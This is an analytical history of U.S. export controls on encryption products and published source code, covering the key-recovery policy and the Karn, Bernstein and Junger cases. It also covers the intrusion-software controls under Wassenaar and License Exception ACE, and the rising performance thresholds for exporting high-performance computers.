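The administration stopped requiring key recovery in two stages, for 56-bit products in September 1998 and for stronger ones a year later. Several pressures contributed to the change, and their timing helps distinguish their effects.

Customers' lack of interest was probably the most important factor at the first stage. In early 1997 companies told the bureau that there was no market for key recovery. A business might want a spare key to its stored files, since an employee could lose the original or leave. It has much less reason to want one for a phone call or a message in transit, which can be repeated if something goes wrong. Police wanted access to both. Foreign customers also objected that American authorities might obtain the keys. A company could satisfy the rule for six months at a time by showing progress on a plan, which may explain why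 officials had many plans but few products. By early 1998 Commerce Secretary William Daley was saying that the policy was right but its implementation was a failure. The Bureau of Industry and Security later deleted the license exception for key recovery products as obsolete.

A group of cryptographers and computer scientists also objected on technical grounds. In *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third Party Encryption*, updated in June 1998, they warned that a store of spare keys gives thieves a new way in, and that building such a system on the scale police wanted would be costly and less secure.

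Key recovery also depended on other governments adopting it, because buyers could otherwise buy from a country that had not. In 1997 the Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, agreed on non-binding guidelines under which national policies "may" allow lawful access to keys. The European Commission expressed strong reservations that October, and Canada, Germany, France and others later relaxed or abandoned their own key recovery rules.

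Foreign products strengthened the companies' case. A 1997 survey by Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, found 656 encryption products from 29 foreign countries, alongside 963 American ones. In June 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted more than 800 foreign products from 35 countries, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. These surveys show that alternatives existed, but not how many people bought them or how good they were. The Bureau of Export Administration quoted the figure of 656 but was not persuaded. It cited a 1995 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA that had found claims of widespread foreign availability inaccurate, and it said that American encryption was generally better.

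The bureau undermined this argument in the same document by reporting that few if any customers checked a product's cryptographic quality before buying. It wrote that they went by price, features and advertised strength, and that some foreign producers used the American controls in their marketing. If so, an inferior foreign product advertised as "128-bit" could still win the sale. The Economic Strategy Institute estimated in 1998 that the policy would cost the American economy $35 billion to $96 billion by 2002, but the estimate included indirect effects throughout the economy, and its wide range suggests it was uncertain.

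Network Associates also showed how to get around the control. It owned Pretty Good Privacy, a 128-bit program without key recovery. It could not freely export the program, but it could legally export a printed book containing the program's specifications. In March 1998 the company announced that a Swiss firm had used the book to build its own version without technical help. A Dutch firm sold that version under the same name.

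Meanwhile the 56-bit threshold lost its value. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, broke a 56-bit key with equipment costing less than $250,000. (The Congressional Research Service says a network of nearly 100,000 PCs did it in 22 hours and 15 minutes, but it appears to have confused the foundation's purpose-built machine with a later search.) Two months afterwards the administration released 56-bit products without the key recovery condition. If a small nonprofit could break such a key, the NSA surely could too, at least for a message it cared about, so the release gave up less than it would have in 1996. It also satisfied companies less, and they soon argued that they needed to sell stronger encryption.

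Congress matters more for the second stage. Some of the bills of 1997 and 1998 would have relaxed the controls and others would have tightened them, and two House committees rewrote the main bill to keep or tighten them. In 1999 Representative Bob Goodlatte reintroduced that bill, which aimed to relax the controls, and gathered 257 co-sponsors, well over half the House. By July 23, five House committees had reported conflicting versions. A Senate committee had approved a separate bill that would have allowed 64-bit exports at once and 128-bit exports by 2002. The administration opposed both bills, then announced its own release eight weeks after the House committees had finished. Neither bill became law, but the administration faced a possible defeat and had good reason to act first and keep control of the details, such as the review and the limits on exports to governments.

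Litigation seems to have mattered least for products. In May 1999 an appeals court ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a professor who wanted to publish encryption source code. But the case was about free speech, other courts had ruled the opposite way, and a victory for source code would not have lifted the restrictions on finished programs or chips.

### What the police and the NSA stood to lose

Courts had long allowed investigators to tap telephones and search files, but encryption could make that authority useless, because an agent with a valid warrant might collect only scrambled data. To protect wiretaps, Congress required telephone companies in 1994 to make their equipment tappable, but the companies did not have to decrypt messages that customers had encrypted. Officials also argued that the NSA had stopped some criminals and terrorists because it read their messages in time, and that a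 message might be worthless if it took a month to decrypt.

Defenders of the controls had a good answer to the usual objection that criminals could get strong encryption from abroad or write it themselves. Police had tapped telephones for decades, and criminals knew this but kept using them because they were cheap, easy and already there. Most people would likewise use whatever encryption came with their computer, so what the most popular American products did by default mattered much more than the existence of 167 strong foreign ones. Even a drug cartel with its own software would sometimes have to deal with banks and airlines, and if those businesses used key recovery, investigators could see at least part of what the cartel was doing.

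The surveys of foreign products do not rebut this argument. But the argument supports controlling the encryption everyone uses, and export controls could do that only indirectly, as long as companies made a single version for all their customers. On September 3, 1997, FBI Director Louis Freeh proposed direct control, telling a Senate committee that manufacturers should have to build key recovery into every encryption product made in the United States or imported. The House Intelligence Committee approved a similar measure, but Gore said that Freeh had spoken for the FBI and that the administration's policy had not changed. Without such a law, an American criminal could legally buy the strongest encryption sold in the country, regardless of the export rules.

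A universal requirement to keep spare keys would also have put every user at risk, because the keys would have been an obvious target for thieves. Strong encryption can hide crimes, but it also prevents crimes such as fraud and the theft of trade secrets. The National Research Council's committee, most of whose members could see the secret evidence, took the intelligence losses seriously and still concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. There was little public evidence of harm. Goodlatte's 1999 bill would have required the Attorney General to compile cases in which encryption had interfered with law enforcement, which suggests that Congress did not have a good list of them.

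On September 21, 1999, five days after announcing the general release, Clinton sent Congress a proposal to help the police in other ways. It would have given the FBI $80 million over four years for a technical center to deal with encryption used by criminals. It would also have protected investigators' access to keys that users had left with third parties, and let investigators keep their decryption methods secret in court. Nobody introduced the proposal as a bill before that Congress ended.

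## Published code and security research: release by exemption

The reviews and license exceptions that freed encryption products suited companies selling to customers they could identify. Source code, the text that programmers write, often reaches people without a sale. A professor can post it on a web page, where anyone who finds it can copy it. Because the professor doesn't know who the readers are, officials can't check them or get the copies back.

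Source code is also a form of expression. People can read it, but a computer cannot normally run it until another program translates it into object code. The Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a federal appeals court ruling on encryption code, reproduces an example from the MIT professor Harold Abelson, who wrote out an ancient method for finding square roots in both English and the programming language Lisp. The method is to make a guess, average it with the number divided by the guess, and repeat. For the square root of 2, a first guess of 1 leads to 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.4142. A trained reader learns the same thing from both versions, but only the Lisp version can make a computer do the calculation. Any license requirement for source code therefore restricts both a tool and a text.

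For years, U.S. export controls covered encryption software even if it was already public. *Demystifying U.S. Encryption Export Controls*, a 1996 guide by the lawyers Altman and McGlone, explains that the State Department's exceptions for encryption depended on a product's purpose, such as running a cash machine. The department had no exception for software that foreigners could already download. The Commerce Department, which took over at the end of that year, exempted most publicly available software but not encryption. Posting encryption code online counted as an export unless the publisher took precautions to prevent foreigners from accessing it.

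### A free book and a restricted disk

In February 1994 Philip Karn, an American engineer, asked the State Department whether he needed a license to export *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier with several encryption programs printed in full. Officials replied within three weeks that the book was outside their jurisdiction. A week later Karn asked about a floppy disk containing the same programs, and the department classed the disk as a munition. He appealed twice within the department and received his final refusal in June 1995, 15 months after asking about the disk.

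Karn sued and lost. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing whether an item belonged on the Munitions List. He could still consider Karn's constitutional claims, and he assumed without deciding that the First Amendment covered the code. But the government was restricting the disk because it could help foreign targets hide their messages, regardless of the ideas the code expressed, so Richey applied a fairly lenient test. Under that test, a restriction must serve an important government interest and limit speech no more than that interest requires.

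Karn argued that the restriction served no purpose because people abroad could already get the code. Richey treated this as a disagreement with the President's foreign policy and declined to examine it. He also found it rational to treat the book and the disk differently, since Karn conceded that using the printed code took more time and effort.

While Karn's appeal was pending, President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce list, and the appeals court sent the case back without reversing Richey. Karn then asked the Commerce Department about the disk and got much the same answer. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Commodity Classification Request for Contents of Computer Diskette* (1997) explained that the government controlled encryption code because of what it could do, regardless of any information it might convey. According to the Congressional Research Service, the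 court later ordered a hearing solely on whether the disk and the printed code differed materially for someone trying to build a working encryption system. New rules in January 2000 allowed the code to be exported, and Karn agreed to have his case dismissed as moot. In his own account, *The Applied Cryptography Case* (2000), he wrote that he had got everything he wanted "for all practical purposes."

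Others had meanwhile shown that the difference between printed and electronic code mattered little in practice. Philip Zimmermann's Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which Network Associates later owned, spread abroad over the internet after its release in 1991. Federal prosecutors investigated him until early 1996 but brought no charges. MIT Press published the source code as a book in 1995. In 1997 Zimmermann's company printed the thousands of pages of code for a new version, and volunteers in Europe scanned the books, corrected the errors and released an international edition.

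Scanning takes effort, as Richey said, but once one person abroad has made a clean copy, everyone else can download it. The restriction on disks could therefore delay foreign access only by the time one group needed to transcribe the book. The government seems to have seen the problem, because when it formally exempted printed code in 1996, it reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan. This left authors unsure whether even a printed book would be exempt.

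### Bernstein's four pages of code

Daniel Bernstein wrote the program Snuffle partly to mock the government's rules, which controlled encryption but not hash functions. A hash function turns a message of any length into a short, fixed-length fingerprint. Three of the programs on Karn's disk were hash functions, and the Commerce Department did not class them as encryption. Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, thought the distinction absurd because anyone could build an encryption system around a hash function. Snuffle showed how in fewer than four printed pages. It left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until a user supplied one.

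The State Department told Bernstein he needed a license to export the program, his academic paper about it, or a set of instructions in English. He sued in February 1995, and that June the department said it did not restrict the paper after all. Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in his favor three times in 1996 and 1997. On May 6, 1999, the Ninth Circuit upheld her decision by two votes to one.

The majority treated the license requirement as a prior restraint, a power to stop speech before publication, which American courts very rarely allow. Officials could refuse a license whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, a limit the judges considered "little better than no constraint at all." The 90-day limit on decisions no longer applied if a case went to the President, and an applicant who was refused a license could not challenge the decision in court.

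The government's main defense was that code, unlike a recipe or a blueprint, can directly control a machine. Judge Betty Fletcher replied that expression does not lose its protection just because it has some practical function. She wrote that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this would not entitle officials to license speech.

In his dissent, Judge Thomas Nelson wrote that most people who obtain encryption code want to protect their messages and have no interest in reading it. He saw exporting the code as closer to supplying a tool than to speaking. He thought Bernstein might have a good claim about his own research but should not have been able to challenge the rules for everyone. Judge Myron Bright joined the majority but saw merit in Nelson's view and suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case. Nelson was probably right about the typical user, but Bernstein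 had filed extensive expert evidence that cryptographers use code to explain their ideas to one another, and the government had filed nothing to rebut it.

Fletcher stressed that the ruling was narrow. It did not treat all software as expression, and it left open whether object code counted. The court left Patel's broader order in place, which also mentioned devices and technology, because judges could not rewrite the regulations line by line to save the valid parts. But that order concerned what Bernstein published, so it did not exempt any company's products from the regulations.

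The Ninth Circuit withdrew the ruling less than five months later, on September 30, and ordered a rehearing by a larger panel (*Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice*, 1999). The government changed the rules before the rehearing, and in April 2000 the court returned the case to Patel, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. By then the Commerce Department had reportedly told Bernstein in writing that he could post his code, but he continued the case because he considered the new rules too burdensome. In 2003 Patel dismissed it without deciding whether the new rules were constitutional, because the government had repeatedly assured her that Bernstein could carry on his work. In *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*, Bernstein (2003) promised to return to court if officials changed their minds.

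### Junger's course website

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, taught a course on computers and the law and wanted to post encryption programs on the course website. In July 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of the five programs he had submitted were controlled. He could export a printed chapter of his textbook that contained encryption code, but he would need a license to export it electronically if the code in it was controlled. Junger did not apply for one. He challenged the rules in court, and in 1998 a district judge ruled against him, finding that encryption code was "inherently functional."

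The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* reversed that decision on April 4, 2000. The appeals court compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate, and held that the First Amendment protects it. The judges did not decide whether the license requirement was lawful, but wrote that national security could outweigh free speech if the government showed that the harm was real and that the requirement would reduce it. Richey had refused to ask for such proof. The judges sent the case back for the lower court to consider under the new rules. Junger settled rather than risk his victory, as he explained in a post republished in LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed*.

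None of the three cases produced a final judgment against the controls. Karn had lost before his case became moot, and Bernstein's victory on appeal was withdrawn. Junger won a ruling that source code is speech, but it did not settle how far the government may regulate that speech. The exemption for public code therefore depends on a regulation that a later administration could change, although the Junger ruling would make a new licensing scheme harder to defend.

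The lawsuits contributed little to the release of finished products, but they probably mattered more for source code. The Congressional Research Service reports that the administration broadened its exception for source code between its draft of late 1999 and the final rule of January 2000, after criticism from companies, privacy groups and internet advocates. At the time, the administration faced a rehearing in Bernstein's case and was waiting for a decision in Junger's. The broader exception answered the critics and reduced the risk of a ruling that might limit the government's power over other kinds of code.

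### From a license to an email

The January 2000 rule required a one-time review for most finished products, but it let people post public source code without review, approval or a waiting period. The publisher could not require a fee or royalty on commercial products made from the code, and had to send the government a copy or the web address by the time the code went online. People could not knowingly send the code to embargoed countries, but posting it where anyone might download it did not violate this ban.

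The government learned from the notices, as it did from the product reviews, what encryption was in circulation. Sending a notice was easy for someone posting a finished program, but awkward for researchers who changed their code often or had not yet published it. In 2002 someone complained on the Politech mailing list that cryptographers had to send software to the National Security Agency before showing it to foreigners, and needed approval if its source code was not public. In October of that year, a Justice Department lawyer told Patel that officials did not want an email every time researchers at a conference changed an algorithm.

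The duty then shrank in stages. In October 2000 the government extended the exemption to public object code made from exempt source code. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software* (2011) removed some of that object code, along with public mass-market programs, from the export regulations. In March 2021 the bureau stopped requiring notice for public source code unless it used "non-standard cryptography," meaning proprietary or unpublished methods that no recognized standards body has adopted. By then so much open-source software contained encryption that officials probably learned little from most notices that they could not find online.

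### Intrusion software, 2013–2022

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added controls related to "intrusion software" to their shared list. The term covers software that evades a device's defenses or monitoring tools and then takes or alters data, or makes the device run someone else's instructions. Researchers had found that European companies were selling such software to governments that used it to spy on dissidents. The controls cover the systems used to create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the technology (in export law, technical information) for developing it. They do not cover the software itself, so a traveler with an infected laptop would not need a license.

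The control on technology caused most of the problems. A security researcher who finds a flaw in a program often writes an exploit, code that uses the flaw, to prove the flaw is real. Explaining the exploit to the program's maker could mean sharing technology for developing intrusion software. If the maker was abroad, or its engineers were foreigners working in the United States, the explanation also counted as an export.

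The Commerce Department's draft of the American rule, published in May 2015, would have required a license to export to every country except Canada. Officials would have denied applications by default for products with rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence, or exploits for software flaws that the software's maker did not yet know about. The department received almost 300 comments, many of them from researchers and companies who said the rule would slow the repair of flaws.

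The draft kept the usual exemption for published information, which had worked for encryption code, but this was little help to careful researchers, who keep a flaw secret until the maker has fixed it. They might have needed a license to tell the maker privately, even though they could have taken the more dangerous step of announcing the flaw publicly, where criminals could see it, without one.

The department never put the draft into force, and American officials went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate. In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response." Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to those responsible for fixing it, or analyzing it with them. Cyber incident response means sharing necessary information about an attack with those responsible for dealing with it. Members also narrowed the control on software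 but did not exempt hacking tools as a class.

The United States adopted the controls in October 2021, together with License Exception ACE (Authorized Cybersecurity Exports), and both took effect in March 2022. American companies therefore got the restriction and the exception at the same time, more than eight years after the original agreement. The exception covers most exports of the controlled items, with limits that depend on the buyer and the country:

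- The exception does not cover exports to Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Syria.
- Government buyers in a much longer list of countries, including China and Russia, need a license. Narrow exceptions allow some cooperation with police and incident response teams in a few of the listed countries, such as Israel and Taiwan.
- Private buyers in China, Russia and certain other countries can receive items under the exception only in some circumstances. They may be banks, insurers, health institutions or subsidiaries of American companies, or the export may be for vulnerability disclosure or incident response.

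The favored private buyers are much the same groups that received strong encryption early, in 1998. In every country, exporters also cannot use the exception if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the item to interfere with a computer system without its owner's permission. A company can therefore sell a testing tool to a firm that checks a bank's defenses at the bank's request, but not to a firm it knows will break into journalists' phones. AI developers have since used a similar test of user and purpose to give vetted defenders cyber capabilities that they withhold from the public.

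### Public material and approved purposes

The source code exemption depends on whether the material is public. Officials can check this by visiting a web address, without judging the strength of the code or the intentions of its readers. The exemption resembles the foreign availability test, since both release items that controls can no longer contain. But the foreign availability test requires that other suppliers already have the item, whereas authors can satisfy the source code exemption by publishing their own work, so it cannot hold back anything an author is determined to release.

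The drawbacks of exempting published code were acceptable for encryption, because it protects far more people than it harms and its methods were already in textbooks. The same exemption would be a poor rule for an exploit against an unpatched flaw, because publishing the exploit does the damage.

The exemptions for security research depend instead on who receives the material and how they will use it. This lets researchers share a dangerous finding privately while the government keeps control over sales to hostile states. These exemptions are harder to enforce, because a company can use an exploit to fix a phone and a spy can use the same exploit to break into it. An exporter can check whether a customer is a bank or a police force, but often has to take the customer's word about the intended use. Neither kind of exemption required anyone to measure how much harm a particular program could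 do.

Most of the reasons for these exemptions apply in any country. Code is easy to copy, a printed program can be scanned, and software makers need to hear about flaws quickly. But the argument against prior restraint depends on the First Amendment and American courts' unusual hostility to licensing speech. The European Convention on Human Rights also protects expression, but it allows restrictions that are lawful and necessary for national security, and it does not ban prior restraints outright. A European government could therefore answer the objections raised in Bernstein by setting clear criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal, and might then be able to keep its license requirement.

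Most governments had less need for the argument because Wassenaar's shared lists already exempted software in the public domain. The United States was one of a few members that refused to apply this exemption to encryption.

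## High-performance computers: raising a performance threshold

A high-performance computer, or supercomputer, is one of the fastest machines of its day. Manufacturers use them to design aircraft and cars, and weapons laboratories use them to simulate nuclear explosions. The United States had exempted published code from export controls. For computers, it instead set a speed above which a computer needed an export license, and repeatedly raised that speed.

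In January 1996, sales of computers to China or Russia needed a license starting at 2,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) for military buyers and 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers. Six years later, the threshold for both was 190,000 MTOPS. The military threshold had risen 95-fold, doubling about every 11 months, and the civilian threshold had risen 27-fold, doubling about every 15 months. If computing speed at a given cost doubled every 18 months, as the National Research Council assumed in its encryption study, it rose only 16-fold over the same period, so officials raised both thresholds faster than computers improved.

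### Measuring a computer for export

Japan began to compete with American supercomputer makers in the early 1980s, and in 1984 the two governments agreed to control exports jointly. For seven years they simply kept a list of the ten or so fastest machines, according to *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford University study of the controls (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart 1995). The governments did not publish the terms, and manufacturers came to see the licensing decisions as arbitrary.

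In 1988 the Commerce Department proposed defining a supercomputer by its speed in floating-point operations, the main kind of arithmetic in scientific calculations. In June 1990 COCOM, the Western export control group, adopted a broader measure called "composite theoretical performance". Expressed in MTOPS, it also counts other operations and allows for differences in word length, the number of bits a processor handles at once. Officials could therefore rate desktop computers and supercomputers on the same scale. A personal computer with a 350-megahertz Pentium II chip, common in the late 1990s, had a rating of about 408 MTOPS. The rating is a theoretical maximum, and a real program may run much more slowly.

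The United States and Japan set their limit at 195 MTOPS in 1991. By early 1993, some workstations, powerful desktop computers used by engineers and film studios, had exceeded it. When President Clinton visited the computer maker Silicon Graphics, an employee challenged him to raise the limit. His administration wanted 2,000 MTOPS but agreed with Japan on 1,500, which the Commerce Department adopted in February 1994.

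### Four tiers of countries

Clinton announced a much larger change in October 1995, and it took effect the following January. Officials sorted countries into four tiers. According to GAO, they considered each country's weapons programs, membership in nonproliferation agreements, export controls, relations with the United States and licensing history, as well as any United Nations sanctions.

| Tier | Countries | When an exporter needed a license in 1996 |
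|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, including Western Europe, Japan and Canada | Never |
| 2 | 106, including Latin America, South Korea and Poland | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers or weapons programs; above 7,000 for civilian buyers |
| 4 | 7, including Iran, Iraq and North Korea | For almost any computer, and officials would normally refuse |

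A company could sell a 5,000-MTOPS computer to a Chinese university without a license, but not to a Chinese missile factory. The company itself had to determine which kind of buyer it was dealing with, which was difficult in China because the U.S. government sometimes had information about a buyer that the exporter lacked.

License applications fell from 459 in fiscal 1995 to 125 in fiscal 1997. From January 1996 through September 1997, American companies exported 3,967 high-performance computers, nearly all without an individual license. About 72% went to tier 1 countries, and 220 machines went to tier 3, including 77 to China. Exporters had to record the final user, but GAO found that some had named a reseller instead.

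### The gap between two bounds

The administration based the new limits largely on work that the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned from Goodman and his co-authors. They argued that a control on fast computers makes sense only if some important military problems require such computers, hostile countries have the skill to work on those problems, and there is a practical way to keep the computers from those countries.

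They derived a lower and an upper bound for the threshold from these conditions. The lower bound is the computing power that governments can no longer keep from a determined buyer. The estimate considered which machines Russia, China and India could build for themselves, and how hard it was to keep track of Western ones. A room-sized machine sold directly by its maker is fairly easy to track, but a small server is much harder if thousands are in use, dealers sell it in many countries and the owner can upgrade it by adding processors. The estimate also allowed up to two years after a product's launch for its market to mature. After that, owners begin replacing their machines, and the maker may not know where the old ones go.

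In mid-1995 Goodman and colleagues put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. They expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

The upper bound is the computing power needed for the least demanding important military use above the lower bound. A government that set its threshold any higher would release the computers needed for that use. The study covered nuclear weapons, code-breaking, the design of conventional weapons and military operations. It identified one group of research and design uses that began at roughly 7,000 MTOPS and one group of operational uses, such as battlefield surveillance and defense against anti-ship missiles, that began at about 10,000.

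In 1995, a government could reasonably have chosen any threshold from about 5,000 to 7,000 MTOPS, depending on how cautious it wanted to be. But the paper forecast that the lower bound would pass 7,000 within about two years. The control could then no longer prevent uses that required at least 7,000 MTOPS, and the upper bound would move up to the next important use. A government can keep raising the threshold as long as important uses remain above the lower bound. When none remain, no threshold satisfies both conditions and the control is no longer justified.

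The authors suspected that this point was near. They thought most military uses were already possible on computers nobody could control, or would be by 2000, and they recommended recalculating both bounds at least once a year. *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, a 1998 follow-up study with the same lead author, concluded that the controls were still workable but much weaker. The researchers had trouble finding uses that were at once extremely important, within a hostile country's abilities, and dependent on computers that governments could still control.

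The reasoning was sound, but the 1995 study had little data behind it. GAO objected that the study offered no empirical evidence that computers of a given speed were uncontrollable. Its criteria were also loose. For example, it said that a product might become hard to track at 200 units or at several thousand. It considered only American military uses, although the assignment included assessing what countries such as China could do with the machines. The lead author told GAO that the government did not collect enough information for such an assessment.

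The administration also did not follow the study closely. It set the civilian limit at 7,000 MTOPS, at the upper bound, but the military limit at 2,000, well below the level the study identified as controllable. Officials could not explain to GAO how they chose the lower figure.

### Computers in a Russian weapons laboratory

In 1997 American computers were found in Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and in Chinese research institutes with possible military links. *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston 1998) describes how these discoveries put supporters of freer trade on the defensive after several years of almost unbroken success. GAO reported that one Russian nuclear weapons laboratory had illegally received 17 machines. In July 1998 IBM East Europe/Asia, a subsidiary of IBM, pleaded guilty to 17 violations of export law and was fined the maximum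 of $8.5 million.

The rules already required a license to sell a weapons laboratory any computer above 2,000 MTOPS, so these sales were not evidence against the 7,000-MTOPS limit for civilian buyers. The problem was more likely that the rules let exporters judge who their customers were.

How much such computers help a nuclear weapons program depends on the country's test data and the kind of weapon it is trying to build. In 1998, two and a half years after the limits rose, a study by the Energy Department, which runs the American nuclear laboratories, concluded that fast computers could help China most, especially if a ban on nuclear tests took effect, because China could use them to study designs it was unable to test. They would add less to Russia's program, which already had extensive test data. After their tests of May 1998, India and Pakistan could probably make better use of machines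 rated at 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS than before. A country building its first, simple bomb would need only personal computers, which no threshold could keep out of its reach.

Congress responded in November 1997 with four new requirements in the defense authorization act for fiscal 1998:

- Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, and the government had ten days to object.
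- Commerce had to check every such computer after delivery.
- Before raising the threshold, the President had to report to Congress on whether foreign suppliers offered comparable computers, what military uses the newly released machines could have, and how those uses would affect national security.
- A higher threshold could not take effect until 180 days after the report. Congress later cut the wait to 60 days.

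The advance notices gave the government back some responsibility for judging buyers, but officials stopped few sales. GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* counted 938 proposed exports to apparently civilian buyers and found that most had gone ahead without a license.

The checks were even less effective. Of the 390 computers that required a check after export in fiscal 1998, Commerce had inspected 104, or about 27%. It reported no problems with any of them. China had not allowed such inspections before June 1998 and controlled their timing after that. By early 2002, Commerce still had more than 700 to do there. Inspectors could confirm a computer's location but usually not how it was being used. Officials at the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO that a user could easily hide the work, and that the inspectors had no training in computers.

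### Five increases in 30 months

The threshold kept rising under the new law. The administration announced one increase in July 1999 and four more by January 2002. The table gives the limits for tier 3 countries.

| Announced | Military buyers (MTOPS) | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 | Governments could not control slower machines for much longer |
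| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 | Computers at the old limits had become widely available |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 | Advances in commercial computers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | Further advances in commercial computers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | Buyers could link smaller machines together |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | Several companies would soon sell servers of this power |

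The separate limits for military and civilian buyers ended in 2000, so it was no longer necessary to distinguish between them below the new threshold. The following year the administration merged tiers 1 and 2.

GAO told Congress in March 2001 that the latest increase was not adequately justified because the President's report did not cover all the important military uses of the computers the increase would release. GAO repeated the criticism in August 2002 after examining the increase to 190,000 MTOPS in more detail.

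President George W. Bush's administration had justified that increase by predicting that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available in early 2002, and it named ten companies that would make them. GAO contacted all ten and found that only one, Unisys, was producing such a server by May. Others planned to start in 2003 or later, or had no plans to make one, because they saw a lack of software and customers for such a powerful machine.

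The prediction had come from industry. A coalition of computer companies, co-chaired by a Unisys executive, had written to Commerce in August 2001 asking for a higher threshold. Commerce looked at manufacturers' websites but did not carry out a formal assessment of foreign availability, the procedure used to decontrol AT-class computers in 1989. Its officials told GAO that the industry had made its case informally and that the department could not afford such assessments.

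The administration had written even less about the dangers. It argued that fast computers would be of little use to countries without experience of them, but did not discuss China and Russia, which had that experience. Only months earlier, the Energy Department had concluded that machines with an effective speed of 10,000 MTOPS or more would significantly help Chinese nuclear designers. Defense officials told GAO that the administration had based the new limit on the market and on what it thought it could control, not on what a military could do with the machines.

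In the Stanford method's terms, officials had calculated a lower bound and ignored the upper one. They might not have found much of an upper bound anyway, since computers of 190,000 MTOPS or less could meet 98% of the Defense Department's own computing needs. GAO thought this figure showed why the government should have studied what rivals would gain. The State Department complained that GAO had not considered what the figure meant for any remaining control. Its point was presumably that a limit protects very little if rivals can still buy computers for 98% of military work.

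### What counts as available

Part of the dispute was over what "available" meant. In 1998 GAO had taken it to mean that a country such as China could buy a comparable computer from a foreign company without restrictions, and found that it mostly could not. Three Japanese companies competed with American ones worldwide, but Japan had similar controls, and two of the three reported no sales to tier 3 countries. One German company had made a few such sales. China, India and Russia could build only small numbers of slower machines.

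The Commerce Department replied that this test was an outdated Cold War concept. The department considered worldwide availability, including American computers already in circulation, because a buyer might get one through a dealer or a third country.

Commerce had a point, since a second-hand American server works as well as a new Japanese one. But its test also lets officials use past American exports to justify further ones. After companies have sold a model freely for two years, officials conclude that nobody can track it any longer and raise the threshold to release the next model. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, then a separate part of the government, acknowledged in its comments to GAO that the United States had helped create foreign availability by exporting computers and parts. A foreign availability finding avoids this circularity because it depends on suppliers outside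 American control.

The administration had more support abroad for loosening the controls than GAO's account suggested. Most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement wanted to remove computer hardware from the shared list. The United States had opposed this in December 2001, partly because the 1998 law required it to measure performance in MTOPS. The shared threshold therefore stayed at 28,000 MTOPS, while American companies could sell computers of up to 190,000 MTOPS to tier 3 countries under a license exception. Other members complained that the United States had acted alone.

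The increase to 190,000 MTOPS probably made little immediate difference to trade. In 2001 Commerce received only 16 license applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS, and it approved 15. Six of the approved sales were to China.

### Linking small machines

The administration's best argument was that buyers no longer needed a single fast computer. In parallel processing, a program divides a problem into parts, and many processors work on them at once. The processors can sit in one cabinet or in a cluster, which is a group of separate computers joined by a network.

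MTOPS limits applied to each computer separately, so an exporter could sell a Pentium II machine rated at 408 MTOPS to China without a license. Five of these machines have a combined rating of 2,040 MTOPS, above the 1996 limit for military buyers, and 466 have a combined rating above 190,000. GAO concluded in December 2000 that controls on individual machines were ineffective for this reason, and the Commerce Department quoted that conclusion to GAO in 2002.

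However, adding up the ratings exaggerates what a cluster can do. A brute-force search for an encryption key is easy to divide among many computers, but a weather simulation is harder to divide because conditions in one area depend on those in neighboring areas, so the computers must keep exchanging results. Two clusters with the same total rating can therefore perform very differently depending on how quickly their computers communicate, which MTOPS did not measure.

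GAO argued that clusters were still a poor substitute. Experts had told it that running a homemade cluster could be harder than building one, because operators without a manufacturer's software had to do much of the work by hand. A Defense Department study of October 2001 found that clusters did not match the overall performance of single American machines, and advised against using clusters as a reason to release every class of fast computer. Within the department, two offices thought hostile countries could already build clusters faster than 190,000 MTOPS, while the Defense Intelligence Agency and the office that reviews export licenses thought serious obstacles remained.

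The State Department accepted that GAO had found gaps in the President's report but thought the main conclusion was right. It argued that clusters could do the great majority of the work, although some of it might take slightly longer. The American weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore were moving from large central computers to clusters of ordinary workstations. This is strong evidence of where the technology was heading, but those laboratories had far more expertise than most of the countries the controls targeted.

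A buyer could also import one computer below the threshold and add processors later. Goodman and his co-authors warned about this in 1995, and GAO suggested rating each computer at the highest speed its owner could upgrade it to. When GAO asked for examples in 1998, government agencies had no evidence that any country of concern had upgraded an American machine this way.

### A new measure in 2006

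By 2002, government and industry experts had been looking for an alternative to MTOPS for more than 15 years. One candidate was a measure called adjusted gigaflops, but the State Department said that it had the same problems as MTOPS and that other Wassenaar members would not accept it. The measure that replaced MTOPS in 2006 was still quite similar to adjusted gigaflops.

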